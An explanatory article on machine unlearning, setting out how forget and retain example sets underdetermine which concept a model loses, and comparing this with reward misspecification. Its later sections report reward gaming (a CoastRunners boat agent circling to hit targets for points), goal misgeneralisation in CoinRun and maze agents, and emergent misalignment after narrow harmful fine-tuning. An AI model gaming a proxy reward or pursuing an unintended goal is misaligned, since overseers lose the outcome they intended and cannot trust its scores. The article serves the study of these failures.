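# Specifying a concept to remove from an AI model through forget and retain examples

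## Removing a concept by giving examples of it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. The field grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data, and researchers began to ask how that right could apply to data already used to train a model. The uses of unlearning have since spread to removing copyrighted books and news articles, toxic text, outdated facts and dangerous knowledge, such as how to make napalm (Liu, 2024, *Machine Unlearning in 2024*).

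People usually name what they want removed from a model, such as a book, a person or a field of knowledge. Most unlearning algorithms cannot work from a name and instead take two lists of examples. The *forget set* holds examples of what the model should lose, such as passages of a novel or question-and-answer pairs about a person. The *retain set* holds examples on which the model should perform as before. A person or procedure, the *curator*, has to turn the request into these two lists.

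### The usual objective

Most current methods for language models are variations on one optimisation problem, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, and each pair (x, y) is a prompt with its response. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget examples, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it does well on the retain examples. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to y after x. The weight λ, zero or greater, sets how much the retain loss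 counts relative to the forget loss. Both terms are averages over listed examples, so the model's behavior on any other input depends on how the parameter changes made for those examples happen to affect it.

The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. *Gradient ascent* uses $\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so it minimizes the log-probability of the forget text, which ordinary training would maximize. This loss has no lower bound, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent on its own in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the model soon lost its general abilities and produced gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

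Their remedy, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), treats each forget example as a bad answer and compares its present probability with its probability under the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This loss cannot fall below zero, and an example contributes less to each training update as the model assigns it a lower probability, so the model moves away from its starting point more slowly. As the constant β approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent.

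Fan and colleagues found a fault in NPO's comparison with the original model. NPO can keep lowering the probability of examples that the original model had barely memorised, and lower it too little for those it had memorised strongly. Their variant, SimNPO, drops $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and instead divides the log-probability by the length of the response. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), models trained with SimNPO often drift away from the original model and lose general performance, because the forget loss has no term to keep them close to it.

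Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes) for forget text at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector, and keeps the activations for retain text close to their values in the original model. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the method and several variants. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), the retain half protects only the harmless text sampled for the retain set.

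### Three benchmarks

Researchers compare these methods on a few shared tests. For the first, *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors. They used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each author, then fine-tuned a model on all the pairs. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and retain the others. Because the authors are fictional, the fine-tuning data are the model's only source of information about them. A second model, trained without the data on the forgotten authors, therefore shows what success would look like. Extra questions about real authors and general world facts test for damage to knowledge that is progressively less related to the forgotten authors.

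*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, written by experts. The questions cover knowledge that leads to, is related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge, because publishing the hazardous knowledge itself would help attackers. They are used only to test whether a model still has the knowledge. In its own experiments, the team used biology papers and passages from the software-sharing site GitHub as forget data, and Wikipedia text as retain data.

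The third benchmark, *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), covers BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It scores an unlearned model on six criteria. Three concern the data's owner, who wants the model not to reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or give any sign that it was trained on it. The other three concern the company running the model, which wants the model to keep its other abilities and the method to handle large removals and successive requests.

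### Deleting data and removing a concept

The same objective serves two goals, and both go by the name of unlearning.

In *data deletion*, the forget set is exactly the data to be removed. If a patient asks a hospital to remove her records from a diagnostic model, the hospital knows which records they are. Zhang and colleagues say that the unlearned model should behave like the *retrained model*, which learned from the training data minus the forget set. Xu and colleagues give a strict version of this goal. Because training involves chance, they require the distribution of parameters after unlearning to equal the distribution after retraining, which agreement on a finite set of prompts does not establish.

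Some early methods met the strict standard by planning for deletion in advance. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes one such method, SISA training, in which engineers divide the data into shards and train a separate model on each. When asked to delete data, they retrain only the models whose shards contained it. This is rarely practical for today's large language models, and most researchers settle for an approximation.

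A model can still give the right answer even after successful data deletion. If the remaining records make a deleted fact easy to infer, a model retrained on them would infer it too, and Liu notes that good performance on the forget set may then be acceptable. A patient who wanted her diagnosis kept secret might disagree, but she would be asking for more than the deletion of her records.

In *concept removal*, the forget set represents the target but does not contain all of it. Li and colleagues want to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, including knowledge that appears in none of the documents they collected. They describe the task as unlearning a whole distribution of knowledge from limited samples, and warn that if they specify that distribution wrongly, "we will either delete too little or too much information". *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) likewise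 defines the forget set as a dataset that "approximates the domain to be removed".

The retrained model is a much weaker standard when the goal is to remove a concept, because retraining without the listed examples leaves every unlisted example in place. To retrain without the concept, somebody would first have to find everything in the training data that carries it, which was the original difficulty. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact or capability may derive from records that nobody can identify, and that a convenient forget set can leave some of them out. The formula doesn't show whether the curator wanted to remove only the listed examples or the whole concept.

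*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a removal request can target. *Observed information* is data that appears explicitly in the training set, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number. *Latent information* is what the model can derive from such data. If one text has Carlos going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another places Susan in Philadelphia, then Carlos's location on Thursday is latent information. *Higher-order concepts* are larger combinations of observed and latent information, such as "Spiderman", "justice" or mathematical reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary.

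They use these terms to distinguish two operations. *Removal* means taking data out before training and then retraining, or doing something provably equivalent, and it can target only observed information. *Suppression* means making certain outputs less likely, either by further training or by a filter around the model. It can target concepts, but without any guarantee. Under these definitions, NPO is a form of suppression, as are most methods for generative models.

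Neither operation guarantees the other. A model may keep information that it no longer outputs, and a model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce that number because it learned what phone numbers look like from thousands of others. Researchers use these terms differently. Xu and colleagues reserve *suppression* for blocking an output while the underlying influence may remain recoverable. They use a separate category, *parametric unlearning*, for methods that change the parameters to remove the target, but they note that such a change does not by itself show that the target is gone.

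Listing the examples to remove is hard under any of these headings, as Bogen and colleagues illustrate with Spiderman. If a company deletes every copyrighted picture of him that it can find, photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween may remain. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form might remove Spiderman, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody asked to lose. Filtering the outputs involves the same choice of examples, since the filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him and would probably learn to do so from pictures that somebody picked.

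### One request at three levels of detail

Unlearning requests differ in how fully they specify what to remove. Liu distinguishes requests where the examples to unlearn are precisely known from those that are "underspecified". Underspecified requests can be divided further by whether the requester supplies any texts. "Forget Harry Potter", a common example in this literature, appears at all three levels of specification.

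The most specific request lists items known to be in the training data. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) provides an example. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and all seven Harry Potter books, and a second model of the same size on the web pages alone. Forgetting Harry Potter can then be defined precisely as making the first model like the second. If the second model learned something about Hogwarts from the web pages, the first is allowed to know it too after unlearning, because the request covered only the seven books.

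MUSE also starts from a known set of books, the Harry Potter novels, which total about 1.1 million tokens, but its retain set complicates the request. That set contains half a million tokens from a Harry Potter fan encyclopedia, as knowledge of the subject that the model should keep. One sample question for the forget set is about what Aunt Petunia tells her son about the frying pan, and one for the retain set is about the spell for opening things. Both facts are in the novels. A model that had read the encyclopedia but not the novels could answer the second question and probably some questions like the first, so requiring the model to fail on questions about the books already goes a little beyond deletion.

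At the middle level, the requester has texts but cannot tell whether the model was trained on them. Publishers are ordinarily in this position with commercial models. A publisher owns the novels but doesn't know whether the model learned the story from them or from reviews, quotations and plot summaries. Liu remarks that just finding all the Harry Potter references in a trillion tokens would be a lot of work, and outsiders seldom have the tokens to search. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) therefore distinguishes a "real" forget set, made of verbatim samples from the training corpus, from an "ideal" one that also includes every passage with the same information in other words.

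The texts can also fail to match what the model has learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) calls this *forget-set misalignment* and traces two failures to it. "Under unlearning" occurs when the texts omit things the model has learned, and "out-of-knowledge unlearning" occurs when they include things it never learned.

The best-known attempt to unlearn Harry Potter, Eldan and Russinovich's *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), is among Liu's underspecified cases. According to Lizzo and Heck, the two researchers used a model with reinforced knowledge of the target to find the words most closely tied to it. They then replaced those words with generic ones and fine-tuned the original model on the result. In Liu's illustration, Mr. Potter ends up studying baking instead of magic. The paper's title names a character, but the material for this kind of unlearning is text from and about a series of novels.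 *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats unlearning a given forget set, the Harry Potter books, as a separate problem from unlearning the whole concept of Harry Potter.

The least specific request gives only the concept's name. In the benchmark *RWKU* (2024), the unlearning method gets a target and the original model, but no forget or retain texts. The model itself can then write passages about the target to use as the forget set. Liu mentions the cruder option of instructing a capable model to pretend that it does not know who Harry Potter is.

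A name alone doesn't specify what a model should forget. "Harry Potter" can mean a character, a series of novels, a set of films or a fictional world, and the name doesn't settle whether the model should also forget J. K. Rowling or that the films exist. Liu similarly asks whether unlearning Joe Biden entails unlearning the colour of Biden's cat. Maini and colleagues ask of former presidents, superheroes and pop stars, who appear throughout the training data, "what does it even mean to forget them?" They used fictional authors instead, partly to avoid such cases.

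*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) observes that a request usually names a work or a behaviour, but the algorithm still needs concrete data. The curator supplies this data as a forget set and a retain set, and the algorithm minimises the same sum at every level, whether the request was seven known files or two words. The *intended concept* is everything the requester wanted removed, including cases that are on neither list. The same passages from the novels could equally be examples of J. K. Rowling's prose, the plot, the characters, or stories about schools for wizards, which raises the question of which concept the two lists pick out.

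## The logical argument: why a finite list fits many concepts

The forget and retain lists usually fit many concepts at once. A concept can be treated as a rule that sorts every possible input into "forget" or "keep". A rule fits the lists if it puts everything in the forget set under "forget" and everything in the retain set under "keep". Each new example eliminates the rules that sort it wrongly, and learning theorists call the remaining rules the *version space*. If several rules remain, the examples alone give no reason to choose one over another, a problem called *underdetermination*.

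### Eleven rules and four examples

Suppose someone wants a model to forget the Harry Potter books, and three yes-or-no features describe every input:

- H: the input is about the Potter books.
- N: the input contains a name from the books.
- Q: the input is a quiz question.

The intended rule is H. Suppose also that only eleven rules are possible. Three use a single feature (H, N or Q). Four are "and" rules (H and N, H and Q, N and Q, or all three). Four are "or" rules (H or N, H or Q, N or Q, or any of the three).

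The curator begins with one example in each set. A quiz question asking for the name of Harry Potter's owl goes into the forget set, and it has all three features. A paragraph about glaciers goes into the retain set, and it has none of them. All eleven rules fit these two examples. Adding a thousand more quiz questions about named Potter characters and a thousand more paragraphs about glaciers would not rule out any of the eleven, because the new examples have the same features as the first two.

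Next the curator adds to the forget set a plot passage in which a boy learns that he is a wizard and nobody is named. The passage has only feature H, so it eliminates the seven rules that would keep it, including N and "H and N". The four remaining rules are H, "H or N", "H or Q" and "any of the three". All four remove everything about the books, but all except H also remove other things.

The curator then expands the retain set with a quiz question about the year of Prince Harry's wedding. The question has features N and Q but not H. The three "or" rules would mark it for forgetting, so H is the only rule that still fits the examples.

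| Example added | List | H | N | Q | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz question naming Harry Potter | forget | yes | yes | yes | 11 |
| Paragraph about glaciers | retain | no | no | no | 11 |
| Plot passage without names | forget | yes | no | no | 4 |
| Quiz question about Prince Harry | retain | no | yes | yes | 1 |

The plot passage and the Prince Harry question would have been enough on their own, and both were needed. Without the plot passage, the remaining rules would be H and the three "and" rules that include H. Under "H and N", the model could still tell every part of the story that doesn't require names. Varied forget examples prevent this *under-removal*. Without the Prince Harry question, the model might lose information about real people called Harry. Preventing this *over-removal* requires a particular kind of retain example.

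Names and the quiz format are *shortcuts*, features that appear with the concept in the data but are not part of it. A *crossed example* has the concept without the shortcut, like the plot passage, or the shortcut without the concept, like the Prince Harry question. *Shortcut unlearning* happens when the model loses the shortcut instead of the concept.

If "forget everything" had been a twelfth rule, the glacier paragraph would have ruled it out. That rule matters in practice because gradient ascent on its own makes a model produce gibberish, which generic retain text helps prevent. But generic retain text doesn't protect the model's knowledge of Prince Harry. The biosecurity lists in the WMDP experiments had a similar gap. They used biology papers as forget examples and Wikipedia text as retain examples, so they fit the rule "forget anything written like a biology paper" as well as "forget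 hazardous biology".

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) divides the retain set in a related way. The *adjacent* part contains examples that are correlated with the forget set and so more sensitive to forgetting, and the *remote* part contains the rest. In one of the paper's scenarios, the data mix offensive and normal comments about the same group of people. If the offensive comments are the forget set, the normal ones are crossed retain examples, because they mention the group without being offensive.

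### Every possible rule, and Goodman's riddle

Four examples were enough only because the list of rules was short. Three yes-or-no features give eight types of input, and a rule could in principle mark any subset of them to be forgotten, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The owl question and the glacier paragraph fix the labels of two types, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules. All four examples leave 16. Even seven labelled types leave two rules, which differ on the eighth, so all eight labels are needed to determine a single rule.

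At every stage, exactly half of the surviving rules forget any given unlabelled type and the other half keep it. The examples therefore give no information about types that are not on the lists. With twenty features, there are about a million types of input, and the curator would need an example of each. To go beyond its examples, a learner has to exclude some rules in advance or prefer some to others. Machine-learning researchers call such an exclusion or preference a *bias*, as in Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980).

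The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty about scientific evidence, which he called the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry illustrates it with emeralds. Suppose that every emerald examined before some future time *t* has been green. Goodman defined a thing as *grue* if it is examined before *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green. The same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, even though the second statement implies that any emerald first examined after *t* will be blue.

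No purely formal test separates good predicates like "green" from bad ones like "grue". Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on which words are basic. He defined *bleen* as blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise.

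Goodman's own solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022), an article from the 1960s that the publisher put online in 2022, argues that this does not solve the problem either. Even if entrenchment does explain how people choose, it is a habit of the people making predictions and does not come from the emeralds they observed.

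Unlearning has a more realistic version of grue. The rule "forget a text if it is about Harry Potter and on the forget list" fits the forget and retain lists perfectly. A model that followed this rule would stop reproducing the listed passages but keep all its other information about the books. This may be the right result for data deletion, but it fails to remove the concept.

### One forget set, several correct results

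*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls data deletion *untraining* and reserves *unlearning* for concept removal. The standard for untraining is the usual one, a model retrained on the training data D without the forget set S. The standard for unlearning is a model retrained on D without S^full, which contains all the examples in D that show the unwanted behaviour or concept.

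Untraining and unlearning can differ greatly. If S contains only typical examples that the model would get right even without training on them, untraining S leaves the model almost unchanged, while unlearning from S may require a large change. Triantafillou and colleagues note that when S is only part of S^full, it "doesn't uniquely specify" the behaviour.

A short argument shows what this costs. Suppose that two different concepts both include everything in S. Let P₁ be the distribution of models retrained without the first concept and P₂ the distribution of models retrained without the second. The unlearning algorithm receives the original model, D and S, which are the same in both cases, so it produces the same distribution U whichever concept the requester meant. For any distance measure *d* that obeys the triangle inequality,

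$$d(P_1,P_2)\;\le\; d(P_1,U)+d(U,P_2).$$

At least one of the two terms on the right must then be half of d(P₁, P₂) or more. So if the two correct results are far apart, every algorithm's output is far from at least one of them. A retain set that fits both concepts doesn't help, since it is the same in both cases.

Data deletion can run into a similar problem when the algorithm has too little information. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study algorithms that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. They prove that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different results after the same deletion. For example, a learner that stores only the largest number in its data will store 9 for both {3, 9} and {8, 9}. After the 9 is deleted, the correct result is 3 for the first dataset and 8 for the second.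 The remaining data would be enough to determine the correct result here, but in concept removal the algorithm can have all the training data and still lack the information needed to identify the concept the requester means.

### How many examples would be enough

The curator's position resembles that of a teacher who chooses examples for a pupil. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how hard this is. Let C be the class of concepts that the pupil considers possible. A *teaching sequence* for a concept c is a list of labelled examples that fits c and no other concept in C. The *teaching dimension* of C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the concept that is hardest to teach:

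$$\mathrm{TD}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\;\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}(c)}|T|,$$

where 𝒯(c) is the set of all teaching sequences for c and |T| is the number of examples in T. The definition assumes nothing about how the pupil chooses among concepts that fit. It requires that *any* learner that fits the examples ends up with the right concept.

In the eleven-rule class, identifying H takes two examples, the plot passage and the Prince Harry question. Identifying each "and" or "or" rule takes three, so the teaching dimension is 3. The class of all 256 rules has a teaching dimension of 8.

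The number of examples needed depends as much on the rivals as on the concept. In Goldman and Kearns's method for a class made up only of "and" rules, the teacher shows one positive example with only the required features, then one negative example for each required feature, identical to the positive one except that it lacks that feature. For H, these are the nameless plot passage and a plain text. A plain text is enough there because the class has no "or" rules and includes the rule that accepts everything.

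Goldman and Kearns also describe a class that is very hard to teach although it looks simple. One concept accepts every input, and each of the others accepts every input but one. For the Potter books, the first concept would be "forget every fact in the books", and each rival would leave out a different fact, such as "forget every fact except the owl's name". Any single example eliminates only one rival, so if the books contain 10,000 facts, the curator must list all 10,000. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) reports an even harder case, an infinite class in which no concept has a finite teaching sequence.

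When the rivals are known, finding the shortest list is equivalent to the standard problem of *minimum set cover*. Each possible example "covers" the rivals it would eliminate, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that cover every rival. Computing the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known fast method always finds it. But Goldman and Kearns cite a result that a greedy method, repeatedly adding the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals, comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. Listing the rivals is harder for a curator than choosing the examples. Someone who never considered that the model might treat the quiz format as part of the concept would have no reason to look for a passage without that format.

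*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* proposes to automate part of this work by searching for a minimal *cover-set* for a concept such as Harry Potter. The procedure starts from a few passages, prompts the model with random partial texts while stimulating the activations related to the concept, and selects a small subset of the synthetic examples this produces. This could make the forget examples much more varied. But if the activations respond to the name "Harry" as well as to the books, some of the new examples may be about Prince Harry, and adding more forget examples will not correct that.

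### What breaks the tie

An unlearning algorithm always returns some model, so something other than the lists settles which surviving rule it follows. Part of the answer lies in how the original model represents its knowledge. Take one small step of gradient descent on the usual objective, with gradient ascent as the forget loss. Write G_f and G_r for the average gradients of log π_θ(y|x) over the forget set and the retain set, and η for the step size. For an unlisted prompt x′ with answer y′, the log-probability changes by approximately

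$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot G_f\;+\;\eta\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot G_r .$$

The first term lowers the probability of answers whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the forget examples, roughly because they rely on the same parameters. The second raises the probability of answers whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the retain examples. If the model uses some of the same parameters for Harry Potter and Prince Harry, its answers about Prince Harry will get worse unless the retain set contains examples similar enough to counteract the first term.

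Chance can also affect which model a training procedure returns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Its simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an epidemic, the case counts determine only the growth rate β − 1/D. A transmission rate of 0.3 with a duration of 10 days and a rate of 0.4 with a duration of 5 days both give 0.2. Pairs that fit the early data identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and which pair the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting guess.

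They found the same pattern in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. On the standard ImageNet test, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Copies that scored almost the same on the standard test had learned different ways of recognising the objects.

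In a second experiment, which looked at shortcuts directly, D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. All 100 resulting models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task. The researchers then measured how closely each model's association of professions with men or women followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models therefore relied on gender far more than others, because the training data allowed this shortcut but didn't require it.

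Later studies suggest that the choice is often more systematic than this. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models example texts with labels that two features predicted equally well. The models were strongly biased towards labelling by sentiment rather than by superficial features such as punctuation. Instructions and more meaningful label names could shift such biases, but strong ones were hard to overcome. The models' parameters did not change during these tests, so the biases existed beforehand.

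Fine-tuning can also reveal a model's existing preferences. A model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as risky financial advice, may become harmful on unrelated questions, as though it had learned to give bad advice in general rather than only bad financial advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried five learning-rate schedules (plans for changing the step size during training) on one such dataset. None led to a clearly less harmful model at a similar or lower training loss. For other sets of questions, the model's activations before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in its scores afterwards. The model's earlier features therefore had some influence on how far the effects of training spread, though results also differed between training datasets.

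The effect of the seed depends on the model's size and the kind of word. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Larger models diverged early in training and then slowly became more alike again, while smaller ones never reconverged. Agreement was least reliable on infrequent words and on content words such as nouns. A curator removing a person or a book is mostly concerned with such words.

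However, agreement between runs does not show that the instructions were complete. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models task descriptions that lacked necessary details and sampled several programs for each. On a large share of the tasks, the models settled on one interpretation every time, with no sign that another was possible. An unlearning method could likewise produce the same removed concept (the set of inputs on which the model actually lost its knowledge) from every seed, and that concept could be wrong.

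### Good preferences and vague edges

A short list can also be enough when the learner prefers some rules to others. Goldman and Kearns compare their measure with an earlier one by Natarajan, which assumes that the learner always picks the narrowest concept that fits. In the eleven-rule example, such a learner needs only the nameless plot passage. Four rules forget that passage, and H is the narrowest of them, so the learner picks H without any retain examples. A learner that always picked the broadest rule would need only the Prince Harry question. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) criticises the classic theory for treating all the fitting rules alike, since modern training methods usually pick one by minimising error plus a penalty.

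A model may still remove the intended concept even when the forget and retain lists fit many concepts. Large language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, and a model that already treats the Potter books as one subject might generalise from a few passages much as a reader would. The same problem arises in reward learning, where an AI system has to infer a goal from limited evidence, and a good guess is possible there too. But the lists cannot guarantee that the model guesses correctly, and more test questions of the kinds already listed cannot check whether it did. The curator has to test inputs on which the rules that fit both lists disagree.

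The example also assumes, for simplicity, that every input clearly has or lacks feature H. Fan fiction, parodies and interviews with the films' actors are about the Potter books to some degree, and reasonable people could classify them differently. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to concepts for which the relevant training examples form a well-defined set. They note that edge detection, the ability to find outlines in an image, may arise from so many different examples that no such set is a natural choice.

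Vagueness makes exact success harder to define, but it also lowers the standard the lists have to meet. Goldman and Kearns suggest a variant of their model in which the teacher only has to rule out concepts that are not close to the target. The curator could then leave the fan fiction undecided but would still need the Prince Harry question.

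## The comparison with a misspecified reward

Engineers who train AI agents by reward face much the same difficulty as a curator. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The engineers want some outcome but have to supply a formula or score that stands in for it, called the *proxy reward*. *Reward misspecification* occurs when the proxy reward is high for behaviour they did not want.

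OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect good racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was still 20 percent higher than human players'.

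### Matching the terms

Just as the researchers wanted the agent to race well and rewarded it with points, a requester wants a concept removed and the curator supplies lists of forget and retain examples. The other terms of the comparison also correspond fairly well.

| Training an agent by reward | Removing a concept |
|---|---|
| Intended reward: what the designers want | Intended concept: what the requester wants gone |
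| Proxy reward: the formula or score they supply | The weighted sum of the forget loss and the retain loss |
| Training environments | Listed examples |
| Deployment, including unforeseen situations | All other inputs |
| The goal that the agent's behaviour fits | Removed concept |

This comparison is an analogy, not an experimental finding, and it is loose in places. A reward function usually assigns a value to every situation, including those that don't occur in training. For example, the CoastRunners score applied in the lagoon before any agent went there. The forget and retain losses, however, have no term for a text that is on neither list.

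The comparison also fits concept removal much better than data deletion, where the target is the listed data itself and so can't differ from the list. Data deletion is the only goal for which *Position* (2026) would keep the term "machine unlearning".

Even when every example is on the right list, the forget loss can be a poor proxy, because a model retrained without the forget set may still do well on it. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) points out that if the forget set is a random sample of the training data, an algorithm that lowers performance on it moves the model away from the retrained one.

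### Wrong instructions and wrong generalisations

The CoastRunners agent did what its score rewarded. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies this failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent remains capable in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing something other than the reward.

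In the main experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward was 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct throughout, but in the training levels the agent could earn it equally well by pursuing the coin or by going right.

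Shortcut unlearning resembles this failure more than it resembles the CoastRunners case. Even if every example is on the right list, unlearning may still remove information about real people called Harry from the model. Langosco and colleagues connect their results to the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in image and language models, and argue that when training is underspecified, goal misgeneralisation is unavoidable if the learner's existing biases do not match the intended behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that if the training situations fit both the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

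A forget set that contains harmless passages is a different problem, and it is misspecification in the strict sense. If a curator fills the forget set for hazardous biology with whole papers, many of the passages will be harmless, and a model that loses ordinary biology has learned what the examples specified.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) separates the objective designers have in mind, the one they write down, and the one the system's behaviour reveals. In unlearning, these correspond to the intended concept, the forget and retain lists with their losses, and the removed concept. Misspecification is a gap between the intended concept and the lists, and misgeneralisation is a gap between the lists and the removed concept.

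Langosco and colleagues offer a simple test for agents. An agent with a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward while doing something unwanted, whereas an agent that has misgeneralised scores poorly on it. Two lists can't score an unlisted input, so the test for unlearning has to be a question about the curator: *which list would the curator have put this input on?*

Suppose a model has lost a fact that the requester wanted to keep. If the curator would have put that fact in the forget set, as with a harmless passage in a biology paper, the instructions were wrong. If the curator would have put it in the retain set, as with the year of Prince Harry's wedding, the model generalised wrongly. Crossed examples can correct a wrong generalisation, but adding examples will not correct wrong instructions if the same faulty procedure selects them.

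Sometimes the question has no clear answer. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, a model unlearned with NPO may stop giving the listed answer but still give the same information in other words. They ask whether this is a failure of NPO, since nobody had settled whether the method was meant to remove particular examples or the knowledge behind them. *Goal Misgeneralization* also leaves open how to classify the behaviour of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings. Deciding would require knowing what the raters had rewarded. Unlearning researchers can usually decide more easily, because they can read the forget and retain sets.

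### How many crossed examples

In CoinRun, the crossed examples are levels where the coin is not at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. In a second game, a mouse looked for cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze during training. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, so the 2% result does not hold in general.

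*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few such levels may be too few. A level is *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the proxy goal there can do substantially worse on the true goal. Suppose a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and training may stop once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the paper proves that if α ≤ ε, training could accept a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. The distinguishing levels are too rare for ignoring the true goal there to lower the policy's average reward by more than ε.

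The same arithmetic applies to a retain set. Suppose that one retain example in 1,000 is crossed and that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. Failing on every crossed example then raises the average retain loss by at most 0.001. If training stops within 0.001 of the optimum, it may return a model that fails on all of them. The usual training loss has no upper limit, so very bad failures on rare examples can raise the average by more than this, but moderate failures can still have little effect on it.

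Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, a shortfall they call *regret*. An agent that ignores the cheese then gets more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an ideal version of this method is robust to goal misgeneralisation. In their grid-world experiments, existing approximations of the method were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes failed.

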